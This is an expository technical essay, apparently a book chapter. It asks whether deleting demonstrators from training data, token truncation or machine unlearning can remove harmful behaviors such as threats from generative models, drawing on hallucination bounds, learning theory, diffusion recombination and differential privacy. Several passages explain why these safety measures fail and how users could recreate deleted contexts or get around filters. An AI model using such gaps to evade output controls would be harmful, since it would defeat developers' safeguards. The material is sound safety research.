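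*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) describes a decoder that uses a classifier to estimate, for each candidate token, the probability that the finished response will be safe if the model continues from there. The decoder cuts the token if the estimate is below a threshold c. If the estimates were exact, any token that completed an unsafe response would have an estimate of 0, so any positive c would prevent unsafe responses, provided that some token always remained available. The decoder would then assign exactly zero probability to a behavior, because the classifier judges strings.

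The estimates come from a trained classifier, so the method removes only what the classifier detects. It also interferes with some responses that would have been safe. With exact estimates, the share of safe responses affected is at most c/(1 − c) times the average of (1 − s)/s over the prompts of safe responses, where s is the model's probability of answering a prompt safely. If s is 0.95 for every prompt, the limit is 5.3% at c = 0.5 and 21% at c = 0.8. Einbinder and colleagues warn that the limit may not hold with learned estimates, and they instead choose c using a separate set of safe responses.

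### Cutting tokens and removing behaviors

Truncation applies to one token at a time, so a string becomes impossible if the rule cuts at least one of its tokens in the context where that token occurs. A behavior is a set of strings, so it becomes impossible only if every string in the set does.

In the example of the five replies, the first word is "No" with probability 0.49, "Please" with 0.44 and "Pay" with 0.07. Top-p with p = 0.9 keeps "No" and "Please", whose probabilities add up to 0.93, and cuts "Pay". All three threats begin with "Pay", so their total probability falls from 7% to zero. With p = 0.95, top-p keeps all three words, and the threats' total stays at 7%.

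A model with a full vocabulary can threaten someone using only common words. The following probabilities are invented for the reply "I hope your boss never hears about this".

| Token | Probability in context | Combined probability of likelier tokens |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| hope | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| your | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| boss | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| never | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| hears | 0.15 | 0.30 |
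| about | 0.40 | 0 |
| this | 0.50 | 0 |
| (end of text) | 0.80 | 0 |

Top-p with p = 0.9 keeps a token if the likelier ones add up to less than 0.9, which is true in every row. Top-k with k = 50 and η-sampling with ε = 0.0009 also keep these tokens. For top-k, this is because at most 40 tokens can be likelier than "never". The whole reply has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁸, far below any threshold that these rules apply to a single token, but none of them applies a threshold to the whole reply.

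Truncation can even make the reply more likely, because rescaling raises the probability of every token that remains. Garcés Arias and colleagues found that top-p with p = 0.9 kept 92% of the probability on average. If it kept exactly that share at each of the nine steps, the reply would become 2.1 times as likely. If the model could phrase a veiled threat in 100,000 such ways, each about as probable as this one, their total probability would be about 0.2% without truncation and 0.4% with it.

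A decoding rule that cuts tokens is unlikely to block every phrasing of a behavior when there are many phrasings. If a rule cut each token independently with probability 4.2%, the rate that Garcés Arias and colleagues found for ε-sampling on ordinary human writing, about 420 of 1,000 threats of 20 tokens each would survive. Threats may contain more unusual words than ordinary writing does, but even at a rate of 20% per token, about 12 would survive, which is enough to keep the behavior in the support.

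Truncation works best on a behavior that consists of a single choice, such as a robot's next move. For the add-one learner, deletion left the harmful action with a probability of about 0.1%. A decoding rule that cuts every action below 1% sets that probability to exactly zero, but it would have kept the action before the deletion.

These zeros come from the decoding program, not the trained model, so anyone who can change the sampling settings can make the excluded strings possible again. Hewitt and colleagues also list as a limitation that it is very difficult to tell which kinds of sequences truncation disallows. A developer who relies on truncation to prevent a behavior has the same difficulty.

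## How much probability goes to unseen outputs, and which ones receive it

In the example of the late borrower, top-p sampling with p = 0.9 cut all three threats because the model gave them only 7% of its probability. If the model had given them 12%, the two polite openings would have totaled 88%, and the threats would have stayed. The effect of a decoding rule, like that of deleting demonstrators, therefore depends on how much probability a model gives to outputs absent from its training data, and on which of those outputs get it.

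### Missing mass

The missing mass is the probability that the next draw from a population will be something that hasn't appeared in the sample so far. The usual estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, is the share of observations that occur exactly once. If 120 of 1,000 observations occur only once, the chance that the next one is new is about 12%.

To see why, suppose one of the 1,000 observations is removed at random. The other 999 lack that item only if it was a singleton, which has a probability of 120 in 1,000. A new draw comes from the same population, so 12% is also a fair estimate of the chance that it will be an unseen item. More precisely, an item with probability p adds p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to the average value of the estimate and p(1 − p)ⁿ to the average missing mass, where n is the number of observations. Summed over all items, the two differ by at most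 1/n.

An estimate can be far off when the sample is small. The 20 messages in the example contain one singleton, the threat to tell the boss, so the estimate is 5%, but the only reply missing from the sample, the threat to tell the wife, has a probability of 1%. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) cites proofs that the error is usually on the order of 1/√n.

The estimate also depends on what counts as the same observation. Nearly every email is unique, so an estimate based on whole emails would put the missing mass near 100%. Kalai and Vempala count facts rather than whole documents, so two differently worded reports of the same lunch are one fact observed twice.

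The same reasoning works for a single kind of output. If 3 of the 120 singletons are threats, there is about a 0.3% chance that the next observation is a threat the sample lacks. If the developer deletes everyone who wrote a threat in the sample, this count falls to zero, but the zero is misleading because the developer used the sample to choose whom to delete. Someone who makes a threat in one message out of a hundred and contributed ten messages has about a 90% chance of having made none in the sample. That person stays in the filtered population and may write threats later.

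Missing mass depends on the population and the sample, and a trained model may give unseen outputs more or less probability than that. In the example, the missing mass is 1%, but the model gives 2.5% to the two replies that are not in the sample.

### Why a calibrated model states false facts

Kalai and Vempala connect the two quantities for calibrated models. They call a model calibrated if, among all the statements to which it gives the same probability, the average probability in the population equals that number. This requirement is weak, because a model that has learned nothing and gives every statement the same probability meets it.

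Suppose the missing mass is 12% and belongs to 1,000 true statements, which are among a million plausible statements absent from the training data. If nothing in the training data distinguishes the true ones, a calibrated model can do no better than spread the 12% evenly over the million. Each statement then gets a probability of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, so the true ones get 0.012% in total and the false ones get almost all of the 12%.

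The theorem turns this into a lower bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton share − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

Here n is the number of training documents, false statements outnumber true ones by a factor of at least e^s, and miscalibration is the distance between the model and a calibrated version of it. A hallucination is any statement that the population never makes, so the hallucination rate is the model's off-support probability, measured over facts rather than strings.

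At 99% confidence, the last term of the bound is about 6.2/√n. For 1,000 documents with 120 singletons, that term is about 20%, so the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. For a million documents with 120,000 singletons, and a million false statements for every true one, a perfectly calibrated model must hallucinate at least 11% of the time.

The proof assumes that each document states at most one fact, that every statement in the training data is true, and that false statements greatly outnumber true ones. It also assumes regularity, which means that after training, no unseen statement is more likely to be true than any other. Kalai and Vempala call this the most important assumption, and they also relax it to let some statements be likelier than average by up to a limited factor.

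The regularity assumption is reasonable for facts like what a stranger ate last Tuesday, but not for arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule from the data. How often people repeat a fact also matters. Publishers and authors list the same article title in many places, so few titles should appear only once in the training data, and the theorem gives no statistical reason for a model to invent references. Early chatbots still invented them, and Kalai and Vempala think limited model capacity may be the cause.

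No better bound is possible in general. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple algorithm that memorizes the facts in its training data and, with a probability equal to the singleton share, states a random unseen fact instead. It is nearly calibrated and hallucinates at a rate no higher than the singleton share.

### Prompts, abstention and base models

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extend the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They asked a state-of-the-art open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

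In their version, each question has one correct answer chosen at random, and the population sometimes answers and sometimes abstains. A question is a singleton if exactly one training example answers it. If N is the number of training examples and every question has at least m wrong answers, then with 99% probability

error rate ≥ singleton share − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

For birthdays, m is 364. With a billion examples and a singleton share of 20%, a calibrated model errs on at least 18.9% of questions. With a million examples, the third term alone lowers the bound by 12 percentage points, so the bound is again weak unless the corpus is large.

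This result follows from a more general one about classification. Suppose half of a set of statements are valid ones from the population and half are random errors, and a statement is classified as valid if its probability under the model exceeds one divided by the number of possible errors. The model's rate of generating errors is then at least about twice its misclassification rate, minus a term for miscalibration and one for the ratio of valid statements to errors. If it misclassifies 10% of the statements and both terms are small, at least about 20% of what it generates is invalid.

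A well-calibrated model that rarely produces invalid output must be good at telling valid output from invalid output. If "invalid" means everything the filtered population would never write, the model has to learn the difference from the filtered data alone.

A model can avoid errors by giving up calibration. For example, a program that looks up a fixed list of questions and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that errors are inevitable only for base models, which have been trained only on log loss. Log loss favors calibration because, if a model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, rescaling that group's probability would lower the loss. Later training can move probability from guesses to abstention, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this by giving no credit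 for "I don't know".

### Innovation without calibration

Das and Srivastava (2026) ask in *Innovation* whether giving up calibration is enough. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it gives to statements absent from its training data, which is 2.5% in the late borrower example.

Their argument still assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, but it assumes little else and does not require the model to be calibrated. If at most K statements in the population are true and U statements are missing from the sample, each unseen statement is true with probability at most K/U. A model that gives positive probability to at least one unseen statement therefore gives some to a false one with probability at least 1 − K/U.

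They also show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the hallucination rate is at least the innovation rate times 1 − K/(δU), where K is the number of true statements and U is the number of unseen statements. With K = 1,000, U = 1,000,000 and δ = 5%, the hallucination rate is at least 98% of the innovation rate with probability at least 95%.

This bound contains no term for the size of the corpus. Under the same assumption, Kalai and Vempala's corresponding bound becomes uninformative once the number of documents exceeds about U/K, which left open the possibility that a large enough corpus would solve the problem. They ruled that out only by also assuming that all unseen statements have the same expected probability. Das and Srivastava show that more data helps only if it makes the model innovate less.

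The researchers tested the link on n-gram models that look back between one and six words, trained on 2,350 short customer reviews. They compared the share of generated texts absent from the training data with the share that judges rejected. The judges were four language models and the researchers themselves, who labeled about 900 texts. The two shares were close for every judge, but the judges only decided whether a text was a review at all, which tests fluency more than truth.

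The theorem applies better to invented birthdays than to human conduct. The model in the example gives 2.5% probability to unseen replies, and 1.5 points of that go to the threat about the wife, which Carl would send, so 60% of its innovation is valid. This is possible because the data contain hints about which unseen replies are likely. Without regularity, an innovation rate is only an upper limit on off-support mass.

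### Learning from positive examples alone

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) studies a game that tests whether enough data would eventually show a model where the population's support ends, without any assumption about probabilities. An adversary secretly picks a language, meaning an infinite set of strings, from a known list of candidates and reveals its strings one at a time so that each eventually appears. After each string, the learner must produce a new one, and it is never told whether its string belongs to the language. The learner succeeds if it makes only finitely many mistakes.

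"Language Generation in the Limit" (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) proves that, for every countable list of candidate languages, one algorithm eventually generates only new, valid strings from the language an adversary picked. This is surprising because the learner usually cannot work out which language that is. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that identifying a language from positive examples fails even for quite simple families of languages, and Dana Angluin later described exactly when it is possible.

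Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, illustrate the difference with sets of integers. The candidates are the set of all integers and, for every integer i, the set of integers from i upward. If the adversary reveals 5, 9 and 12, the learner can safely answer 13, because every candidate that contains those three numbers also contains 13, but it cannot tell whether 4 belongs to the set.

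The learner could guess that the language starts at the smallest number it has seen. This guess is eventually right if the language has a smallest number. If the language is the set of all integers, the smallest number seen keeps falling and the guess is always too narrow. A learner that eventually switches to guessing "all integers" is right in that case, but the adversary could have been revealing a set with a smallest number. The general algorithm avoids this problem by generating from smaller and smaller candidate sets, which keeps its outputs valid but may leave out most of the language.

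### Breadth, validity and negative examples

Kalavasis and colleagues' theorem about breadth and validity rules out a generator whose support matches the unseen part of the language. The theorem depends on the difficulty of identifying the language. If a next-token generator did match the unseen part, a program could check whether any given string is in its support, because the generator builds strings one token at a time. The learner could then compare the support with each candidate language and identify the right one. Gold and Angluin proved that this identification is impossible for most collections of languages.

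In the later work, Kalavasis and colleagues prove that exact breadth is possible only for collections whose languages a learner can identify, whatever kind of generator is used. Letting the generator miss a finite number of valid strings makes breadth achievable for somewhat more collections, but still not for the collection of regular languages, which are far simpler than any human language.

With positive examples alone, nothing ever rules out a candidate that contains every valid string and some invalid ones. Negative examples remove this obstacle. Suppose the learner always guesses the first candidate on its list that fits all the examples so far. A candidate fails when it lacks a string marked valid or contains one marked invalid. Every wrong candidate ahead of the true one eventually fails, so the learner reaches the true one and stays there.

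Kleinberg and Mullainathan illustrate this for deletion with two candidates, the set of all strings and the set of even-length strings. If a developer deletes every odd-length string from a corpus, the learner receives only even-length strings. It would receive the same strings if odd-length ones were allowed but had not yet come up. No fixed number of even-length examples can rule out odd-length strings, since the next string could always be odd.

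Real training data are sampled rather than chosen by an adversary, so absence carries some information. If odd strings made up 5% of the population, the chance that 1,000 draws contained none would be about 5 × 10⁻²³. If n draws contain no instance of a behavior, its rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. A million messages without a threat are evidence that threats are rarer than about 3 in a million, but not that they are forbidden. The calculation also assumes that someone has already decided to count threats. A learner has to discover which absences are meaningful among the countless features that never appear in its data.

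A developer who deletes Carl's messages loses useful information, since his threats could have served as the kind of negative examples the theorem requires. To use them, the developer would have to mark individual messages, because half of what Carl writes is "Please pay by Friday", and a model that learned to avoid everything he wrote would also avoid an ordinary reminder. Even then, three marked threats would rule out only three strings, and the theorem requires the negative examples to eventually cover every string outside the language.

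### Mistakes that never stop

Kleinberg and Mullainathan allow only a finite number of mistakes, but real models keep making them. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, let the learner err forever and limit only the share of steps at which it errs. This share can approach zero even if the learner makes infinitely many mistakes. For example, a learner that errs only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has made 1,000 mistakes by step one million, a share of 0.1%, and the share keeps falling.

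Permitting a learner to output some share of invalid strings provably makes more collections of languages learnable. Each increase in the permitted share makes still more learnable, because for any share between 0 and 1, some collection is learnable at that share but at no lower one. For some collections, an adversary can prevent the learner from producing any valid string.

All of these collections are uncountable, so no list, even an infinite one, can include all their languages. The languages that computer programs can define form a countable collection, for which a finite number of mistakes is enough. The hierarchy therefore gives no minimum error rate for a model of human text.

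One of their distinctions does matter for measuring off-support mass, because a learner that may repeat itself can have a low error rate even though most of its distinct outputs are wrong. If a model writes "No rush" 980 times and 20 different threats once each, its error rate is 2%, but 20 of its 21 distinct outputs are threats. The error rate is the better guide to how often a user sees a threat, while a blocklist would need to list all 20 threats.

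### Outputs between the examples

The theorems about unseen facts treat all unseen outputs alike, but neural networks give more probability to those that lie between their training examples or combine parts of them.

The diffusion model of Aithal and colleagues produced some numbers between its three peaks, a simple case of outputs that fall between training examples. These outputs became rarer when the researchers trained on more examples, and they were much rarer when the peaks were farther apart. In two dimensions, with 25 peaks on a square grid, the spurious points also lay between neighboring peaks.

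The cause is a steep step in the function that the network has to learn. When a diffusion model removes noise, it estimates which clean value a noisy one came from. If the peaks at 1 and 2 each have a standard deviation of 0.05, and the added noise does too, the chance that a noisy number came from the upper peak rises from 10% to 90% as the number moves from 1.489 to 1.511. If the peak were known, the best estimate would lie halfway between the noisy number and the center of that peak. The ideal estimate averages over both peaks, weighted by their probability, so it jumps from about 1.3 to about 1.7 within an interval of 0.02. The network is a smooth function and spreads the jump over a wider interval. For noisy numbers in that interval, it estimates clean values between the peaks, and some samples end up there.

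Aithal and colleagues saw a similar effect in images of simple shapes. No training image contained the same shape twice, yet the model generated some that did. The researchers could often recognize these outputs because the model's estimate of the final image kept changing during the last steps of generation. A filter based on this removed more than 95% of the spurious outputs and kept 96% of the others. It would probably miss unwanted outputs whose estimates stay stable.

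These results suggest that deleting a behavior from the training data might work best when nothing similar remains. For example, if a developer deleted all the numbers around 2, the nearest remaining peaks would be two units apart instead of one, and the model would probably produce few numbers near 2.

### Familiar parts in new combinations

When a model builds its outputs from parts, distance from the training data is a poor guide to which unseen outputs receive probability. In *An Analytic Theory of Creativity in Convolutional Diffusion Models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) argue that diffusion models produce new images by building them from parts. They note that a diffusion model that learned its training objective perfectly would only reproduce its training images, so new images must come from something that prevents a perfect fit.

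Kamb and Ganguli identify two restrictions in convolutional networks, a common type of image network. Each pixel's estimate depends only on a small window around it, and the network applies the same rule at every position. The best possible network under these restrictions compares each window with patches from any position in any training image and moves the pixel toward the centers of the patches that fit best. Neighboring windows have to agree where they overlap, but distant ones can follow different training images, so the output is a mosaic of training patches. They used this rule to predict the images that trained convolutional networks would produce from the same starting noise, with a median r² of 0.9 or more. The predictions were less accurate for networks that also use attention, which lets distant parts of an image influence each other.

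For example, suppose the training set has two images, each a row of ten pixels, one all black and the other all white, and each window covers a pixel and its immediate neighbors. A pixel keeps its color if most pixels in its window have that color, so the process can settle on any pattern in which every black or white stretch is at least two pixels long. There are 68 such patterns, and 66 of them are new. One is black on the left half and white on the right, so it differs from each training image in five pixels, the greatest possible distance from both at once.

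If that half-and-half image were in the training set and the developer deleted it before training, the model could still produce it, because every window inside it either matches one of the two remaining images or has a majority of one color. Deleting an image removes only the patches that occur in no other training image.

Text models with a short memory recombine in the same way. Kalai and colleagues give the example of "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind". A model that predicts each word from the previous two must choose between "her" and "his" based only on "out of". It assigns the same probabilities in both sentences, so if they are equally common it gets at least half of them wrong. One such error, "She lost it and was completely out of his mind", consists entirely of three-word sequences from the training data.

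N-gram models that look back further build their outputs from longer pieces of the training text. Das and Srivastava repeated an experiment by Miao and Kearns on invented personal records, each with a name, a date and place of birth, a degree, a university, a job and an employer. Every new record their n-gram models produced was false, and models that looked back three or more words rarely produced one.

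New combinations and gibberish differ in how much probability the model gives them. In the example of the late borrower, the model writes "Pay today or I tell your" with probability 0.07 and then continues with "landlord" about one time in seven, which gives the 0.01 in the table. If "Angeles" had the probability of 3 × 10⁻⁸ estimated earlier for the lowest-ranked token, the reply ending in "your Angeles" would have a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁹. Neither reply is in the population, but the model would send the "landlord" reply about five million times as often.

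Gibberish strings can receive a lot of probability in total because there are so many of them, as in the smoothed 5-gram model, whose output soon lapsed into fragments. Kalai and Vempala note that hallucination was not a major problem for old models that predicted each word from the previous two, because most of their output was gibberish. These models gave calibrated probabilities for single words but produced few statements coherent enough to be false. As models improve, the probability they assign outside the support shifts from gibberish to plausible text.

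Deleting a combination of features from the training data does little to stop this if the individual features remain. Suppose 10% of the remaining messages concern late repayments and 2% contain threats, for instance in fiction, but none contains both. A model that treats the two features as independent gives their combination a probability of 0.2%, which raises its loss on the filtered data by only about 0.002 nats per message.

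## What subtracting demonstrators does to the distribution being imitated

A model trained after some demonstrators are removed imitates those who remain. How much of a behavior is left depends on whether any of them do it, and on whether any of them ever had the chance to.

### The arithmetic of deletion

In the population's mixture, p(y) = Σ w_i p_i(y), person i has the weight w_i and the personal distribution p_i. If the deleted people have a combined weight of W, the filtered population is

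p′(y) = Σ_kept w_i p_i(y) / (1 − W)

where the sum covers only the people who remain. Dividing by 1 − W makes their weights add up to one again. In the example of the late borrower, deleting Carl means W = 0.1, so Ana's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.56 and Ben's from 0.4 to 0.44. The reply "No rush" rises from 0.50 to 0.56, "Please pay by Friday" falls from 0.45 to 0.44, and every threat falls to zero.

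Deleting authors who supply a fraction W of the text can raise an output's probability by a factor of at most 1/(1 − W), because the remaining people's total contribution to that probability cannot exceed everyone's. "No rush" reaches the maximum, 1.11 in this example, because Carl never wrote it. If the deleted authors supply 1% of the text, no output's probability rises by more than about 1% in relative terms. Deletion can lower a probability by any factor, or reduce it to zero.

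### Behavior that others share

Suppose that 1% of authors make a threat in 20% of their messages, the other 99% do so in 0.1% of theirs, and everyone writes the same amount. The population's rate is

0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00299

or about 0.30%. Deleting the 1% lowers it to 0.10%. The deleted authors wrote two thirds of all the threats, and the remaining third came from people who hardly ever threaten anyone but are 99 times as numerous.

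The table varies the numbers. The first row is the case above.

| Share of text deleted | Deleted authors' rate | Other authors' rate | Rate before | Rate after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 0.1% | 0.30% | 0.10% | 3-fold |
| 5% | 20% | 0.1% | 1.10% | 0.10% | 11-fold |
| 1% | 100% | 0.1% | 1.10% | 0.10% | 11-fold |
| 1% | 20% | 0.001% | 0.201% | 0.001% | 201-fold |

The weights are shares of text rather than of people, so the second row applies if the worst 1% of people write 5% of the text. In the third row, the deleted authors write only threats, but the rate still falls only to 0.10%, because the rate after deletion is always the rate among the people who remain.

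Deleting more authors lowers the remaining 0.1% rate of threats only if some authors make threats more often than others. If a tenth of them make threats in 1% of their messages and the rest never do, deleting that tenth would bring the rate to zero, but the developer has to find them first. Checking ten messages from each author would expose only about 10% of that tenth, and deleting those authors would lower the rate only to 0.091%.

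### Behavior that only the deleted authors showed

Now suppose the other 99% never threaten anyone. Filtering then lowers the population's rate of threats from 0.20% to exactly zero. Any probability the trained model assigns to threats is outside the support of its training data and comes from generalization.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes a case of this kind. The developers of CommonCanvas, an image generator, trained it only on images with Creative Commons licenses. The training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it did contain personal photographs in which the character appears, such as ones from Disney World. The model can still generate images that a court might judge substantially similar to Mickey Mouse. Excluding the people who drew the copyrighted pictures did not remove the character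 from the data, because other people had photographed it. The example is a single picture, so it shows that such outputs are possible but not how often they occur.

The filtered data contain some evidence against the deleted behavior, because the remaining authors faced the same situations and did something else. If a model assigns 5% probability to threats in replies to late borrowers, its loss on each real reply rises by about 0.05 nats. But if one text in 10,000 is such a reply, the average loss rises by only 0.000005 nats per text, so training does little to correct the error.

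### Contexts that only the deleted authors entered

People usually use a language model by giving it a context x and sampling a continuation. The population's distribution over continuations y is

p(y | x) = Σ w_i p_i(x) p_i(y | x) / Σ w_i p_i(x)

A person's influence in a context depends on how often that person is in it, and this is how a prompt changes the mixture weights. If filtering deletes everyone with a positive p_i(x), both sums are zero, so the filtered population has no conditional distribution in that context.

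Suppose that the only people who ever negotiated with ransomware victims were criminals, and that the developer removed their data from the training set. The filtered data contain no such negotiations, so the log loss has no term for them. A model that advises the victim to call the police can have exactly the same loss as a model that doubles the ransom. The filtered population never acts in this context, so the question of whether either model stays within that population's behavior has no answer. Each model's behavior here is extrapolated from other contexts.

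Deletion can make a harmful action more likely in such a context. The imitation learner with the add-one rule took a harmful action about 5% of the time when 50 of its 1,000 demonstrations showed it. If all 1,000 came from people whose data the developer deletes, the learner has no data for the situation and chooses at random among its ten possible actions, which doubles the rate to 10%. If two harmless demonstrations from someone else remained, the rate would still be one in twelve, or about 8%.

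A neural network would probably generalize from similar contexts instead, but the filtered data don't determine which contexts it will treat as similar. It might answer the victim the way a help desk answers a customer, or the way a kidnapper in a novel answers a family. A user can also easily recreate a deleted context by typing it in. Bogen and colleagues describe a related problem, in which a user supplies deleted information in the prompt and the model can reason about it as if it had never been missing.

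### People, documents and behaviors

The data left after a deletion depend on whether the developer deletes a person, a document or a behavior. Suppose Carl sent 500 reminders and 500 threats, a newspaper printed one of the threats when it reported on his trial, and a novelist invented a blackmailer who writes much like Carl.

- If the developer deletes Carl, his reminders disappear along with his threats, but the newspaper report and the novel remain.
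- If the developer deletes the one message that the newspaper quoted, 499 other threats remain, as does the newspaper's copy of the deleted one.
- If the developer deletes the behavior, every threat goes, including the ones in the newspaper and the novel, but Carl's reminders remain.

The reminders left over from Carl are harmless to read, but they may carry other habits of his. In Dixit's experiment, removing every hostile step from the records of software agents barely changed how often the trained model leaked information.

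Deleting a person's data requires knowing which examples are theirs, and Bogen and colleagues note that training sets are seldom organized to show whom each example relates to. It can also be unclear what a request covers. A request to delete someone's photographs might or might not include family pictures, or pictures with the person in the background. Even if a developer deletes everything about a person, a model that has learned from many similar people may still correctly guess something about that person's health when a user supplies their address and age.

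A model can still generate the text of a deleted document because the document resembles others. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a phone number, which a model may generate because it has learned what phone numbers look like. A model that wrote random seven-digit numbers would produce any given one about once in ten million tries. By the same reasoning, it would produce a short threat much more often, since there are far fewer plausible ways to end "Pay today or I tell your".

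Behaviors are the hardest to delete because someone has to decide where they end. Removing every copyrighted image of Spiderman leaves photographs of people dressed in Spiderman costumes for Halloween, while removing comic books, spiders and the colors red and blue would delete much unrelated data. Bogen and colleagues similarly point out that a high school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, so a developer who wanted to remove that ability would have to delete ordinary chemistry as well.

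### Removing data and suppressing outputs

Machine unlearning tries to undo the effect of particular training data without training a new model. Bogen and colleagues distinguish two goals that researchers often pursue under that name. Removal eliminates the influence of chosen data on a model's parameters, and its usual standard is retraining from scratch without that data. Suppression makes chosen content less likely in a model's outputs, either through further training or by adding a filter around the model.

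Blocking a kind of output and removing the influence of training data are separate goals, and achieving one doesn't ensure the other. A filter that blocks threats leaves the influence of Carl's messages in the model, and someone who gets around the filter may bring it out. Retraining without Carl's messages removes their influence, but the model can still write a threat like his. Bogen and colleagues say that removal might make similar outputs less likely but can't guarantee it.

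Deleting demonstrators before training is the most complete form of removal, because the model never learns from them. This supports a strong claim that their texts did not shape the model, but it doesn't support an equally strong claim about what the model will output. Blocklists and safety classifiers are forms of suppression, and they may need the material that removal discards. Bogen and colleagues observe that a filter for Spiderman needs information about what Spiderman looks like. Carl's threats would also be useful for training a classifier, even if the language model is never trained on them.

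### What closeness to a retrained model guarantees

Many unlearning methods aim to produce a model close to the one that retraining without the removed data would give. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) argues that this is the wrong target, because closeness to a retrained model does not guarantee anything about what the model outputs.

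Part of the argument concerns small changes to a model's parameters. In a model that computes a × b × x, with a = 1,000, a change of 0.001 in b shifts the output by x. In five image classifiers, flipping the signs of some first-layer weights changed the weights by at most 2% overall, but it changed the top label for between 24% and 99% of images, depending on the classifier.

This is a good reason not to measure unlearning by the distance between two sets of weights. It is weaker against formal certificates, which compare the probabilities of ending up with particular models. An unlearning method is (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from retraining if, for every set T of models,

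P(unlearning gives a model in T) ≤ e^ε × P(retraining gives a model in T) + δ

and the same holds with the two methods swapped. Here ε has nothing to do with the threshold in ε-support. T could be the set of models that threaten late borrowers more than 1% of the time, so the certificate does limit conduct, relative to retraining.

The limit applies to probabilities over many training runs and constrains any one pair of models less tightly. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Unseen Threat* that tiny changes to an input can expose differences between an unlearned model and a retrained one, even when a certificate holds. On a standard set of small photographs, more than 7% of the forgotten images showed what they call residual knowledge, meaning that the unlearned model was more likely than a retrained one to recognize slightly altered versions of the image.

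The more serious objection for a developer who removes people from the training data is that the retrained model may itself misbehave, and a perfect imitation of it would misbehave in the same way. Alkhatib and colleagues got recognizable pictures of SpongeBob from a version of CommonCanvas. They also cite work on language models that had unlearned the Harry Potter novels but could still infer much about the stories from sources such as Wikipedia. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, retraining a classifier without some of the images cut its accuracy on them from 84% to 33%. But when the classifier could list enough labels to include the right one about 95% of the time, its lists for those images contained the right label almost as often as before.

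It may be hard to check whether a developer deleted certain people's data, because a training log can be poor evidence of deletion. Alkhatib and colleagues cite a proof that, under some assumptions, a model's owner can present a training history that never uses a person's data but arrives at the same parameters as a history that used it.

One proposal certifies a model's outputs without reference to a retrained model. A test compares each output with a reference answer. The model must pass on at least a share 1 − α of the cases it should retain and fail on at least a share β of those it should forget. With α = 5% and β = 99%, for instance, it could reproduce the forgotten answers in at most 1% of those cases.

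Alkhatib and colleagues also answer three objections. Privacy law often concerns whether a company used someone's data at all, which no test of outputs can settle, so they recommend separate work on that question. Someone also has to specify the test in advance. They consider this an advantage because it makes the harm explicit, but it removes some of the appeal of deleting people from the training data, which seemed to let developers avoid defining a threat. Finally, the guarantee assumes that the test cases resemble those the model will meet later, which may not be true when someone deliberately probes it. They think statistical methods for shifting data can handle this. For safety, this objection is probably the hardest of the three, because people who want a threat from a model will look for unusual prompts.

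### How much deleting a few records can change

Unlearning researchers took their inequality from differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single training record on a model. Training is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one record and any set T of models, the probability that training on one dataset produces a model in T is at most e^ε times the probability that training on the other does. These probabilities come from random noise that the training program adds.

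This guarantee also limits what deletion can achieve. Let r be the probability that a model trained on all the data, and then sampled once, makes a threat. Sampling a reply is a further random step that uses only the model, not the data, so the same factor applies to r. Deleting one record therefore leaves a probability of at least e^(−ε) r. Deleting a second record multiplies the minimum by e^(−ε) again, and after k deletions

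r′ ≥ e^(−kε) r

This is the group-privacy limit, which Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) prove in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* for an attacker who may change, add or delete k training records. The attacker must alter at least ln(τ)/ε records to cut a quantity by a factor of τ. Their actual attacks on private learners achieved less than the bound allows, so a deletion may also change a model less than the limit permits.

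The table gives the lowest rate that the limit allows if the model starts at 0.003, the 0.30% of the earlier example.

| Records deleted | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0030 | 0.0027 | 0.0004 |
| 10 | 0.0027 | 0.0011 | 6 × 10⁻¹² |
| 100 | 0.0011 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁹⁰ |

With ε = 0.01, lowering the rate from 0.30% to 0.10% takes at least 110 deletions, and no finite number of deletions can lower it to zero. Privacy makes deletion less effective, because if training hides whether Carl's messages were in the data, deleting them can hardly change the model. But the limit is too weak to matter for large deletions. Removing 10,000 records at ε = 0.1 gives a factor of e^(−1000), which permits practically any reduction.

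In practice the guarantee usually includes a small allowance δ, and then the minimum can reach zero. For a probability, Ma and colleagues' bound becomes

r′ ≥ e^(−kε) (r + c) − c, where c = δ/(e^ε − 1)

and the minimum is zero if the right side is negative. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model of that name which Google trained with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, so c is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹. Starting from a rate of 0.30%, the bound stays above zero for up to nine deleted records and disappears at the tenth.

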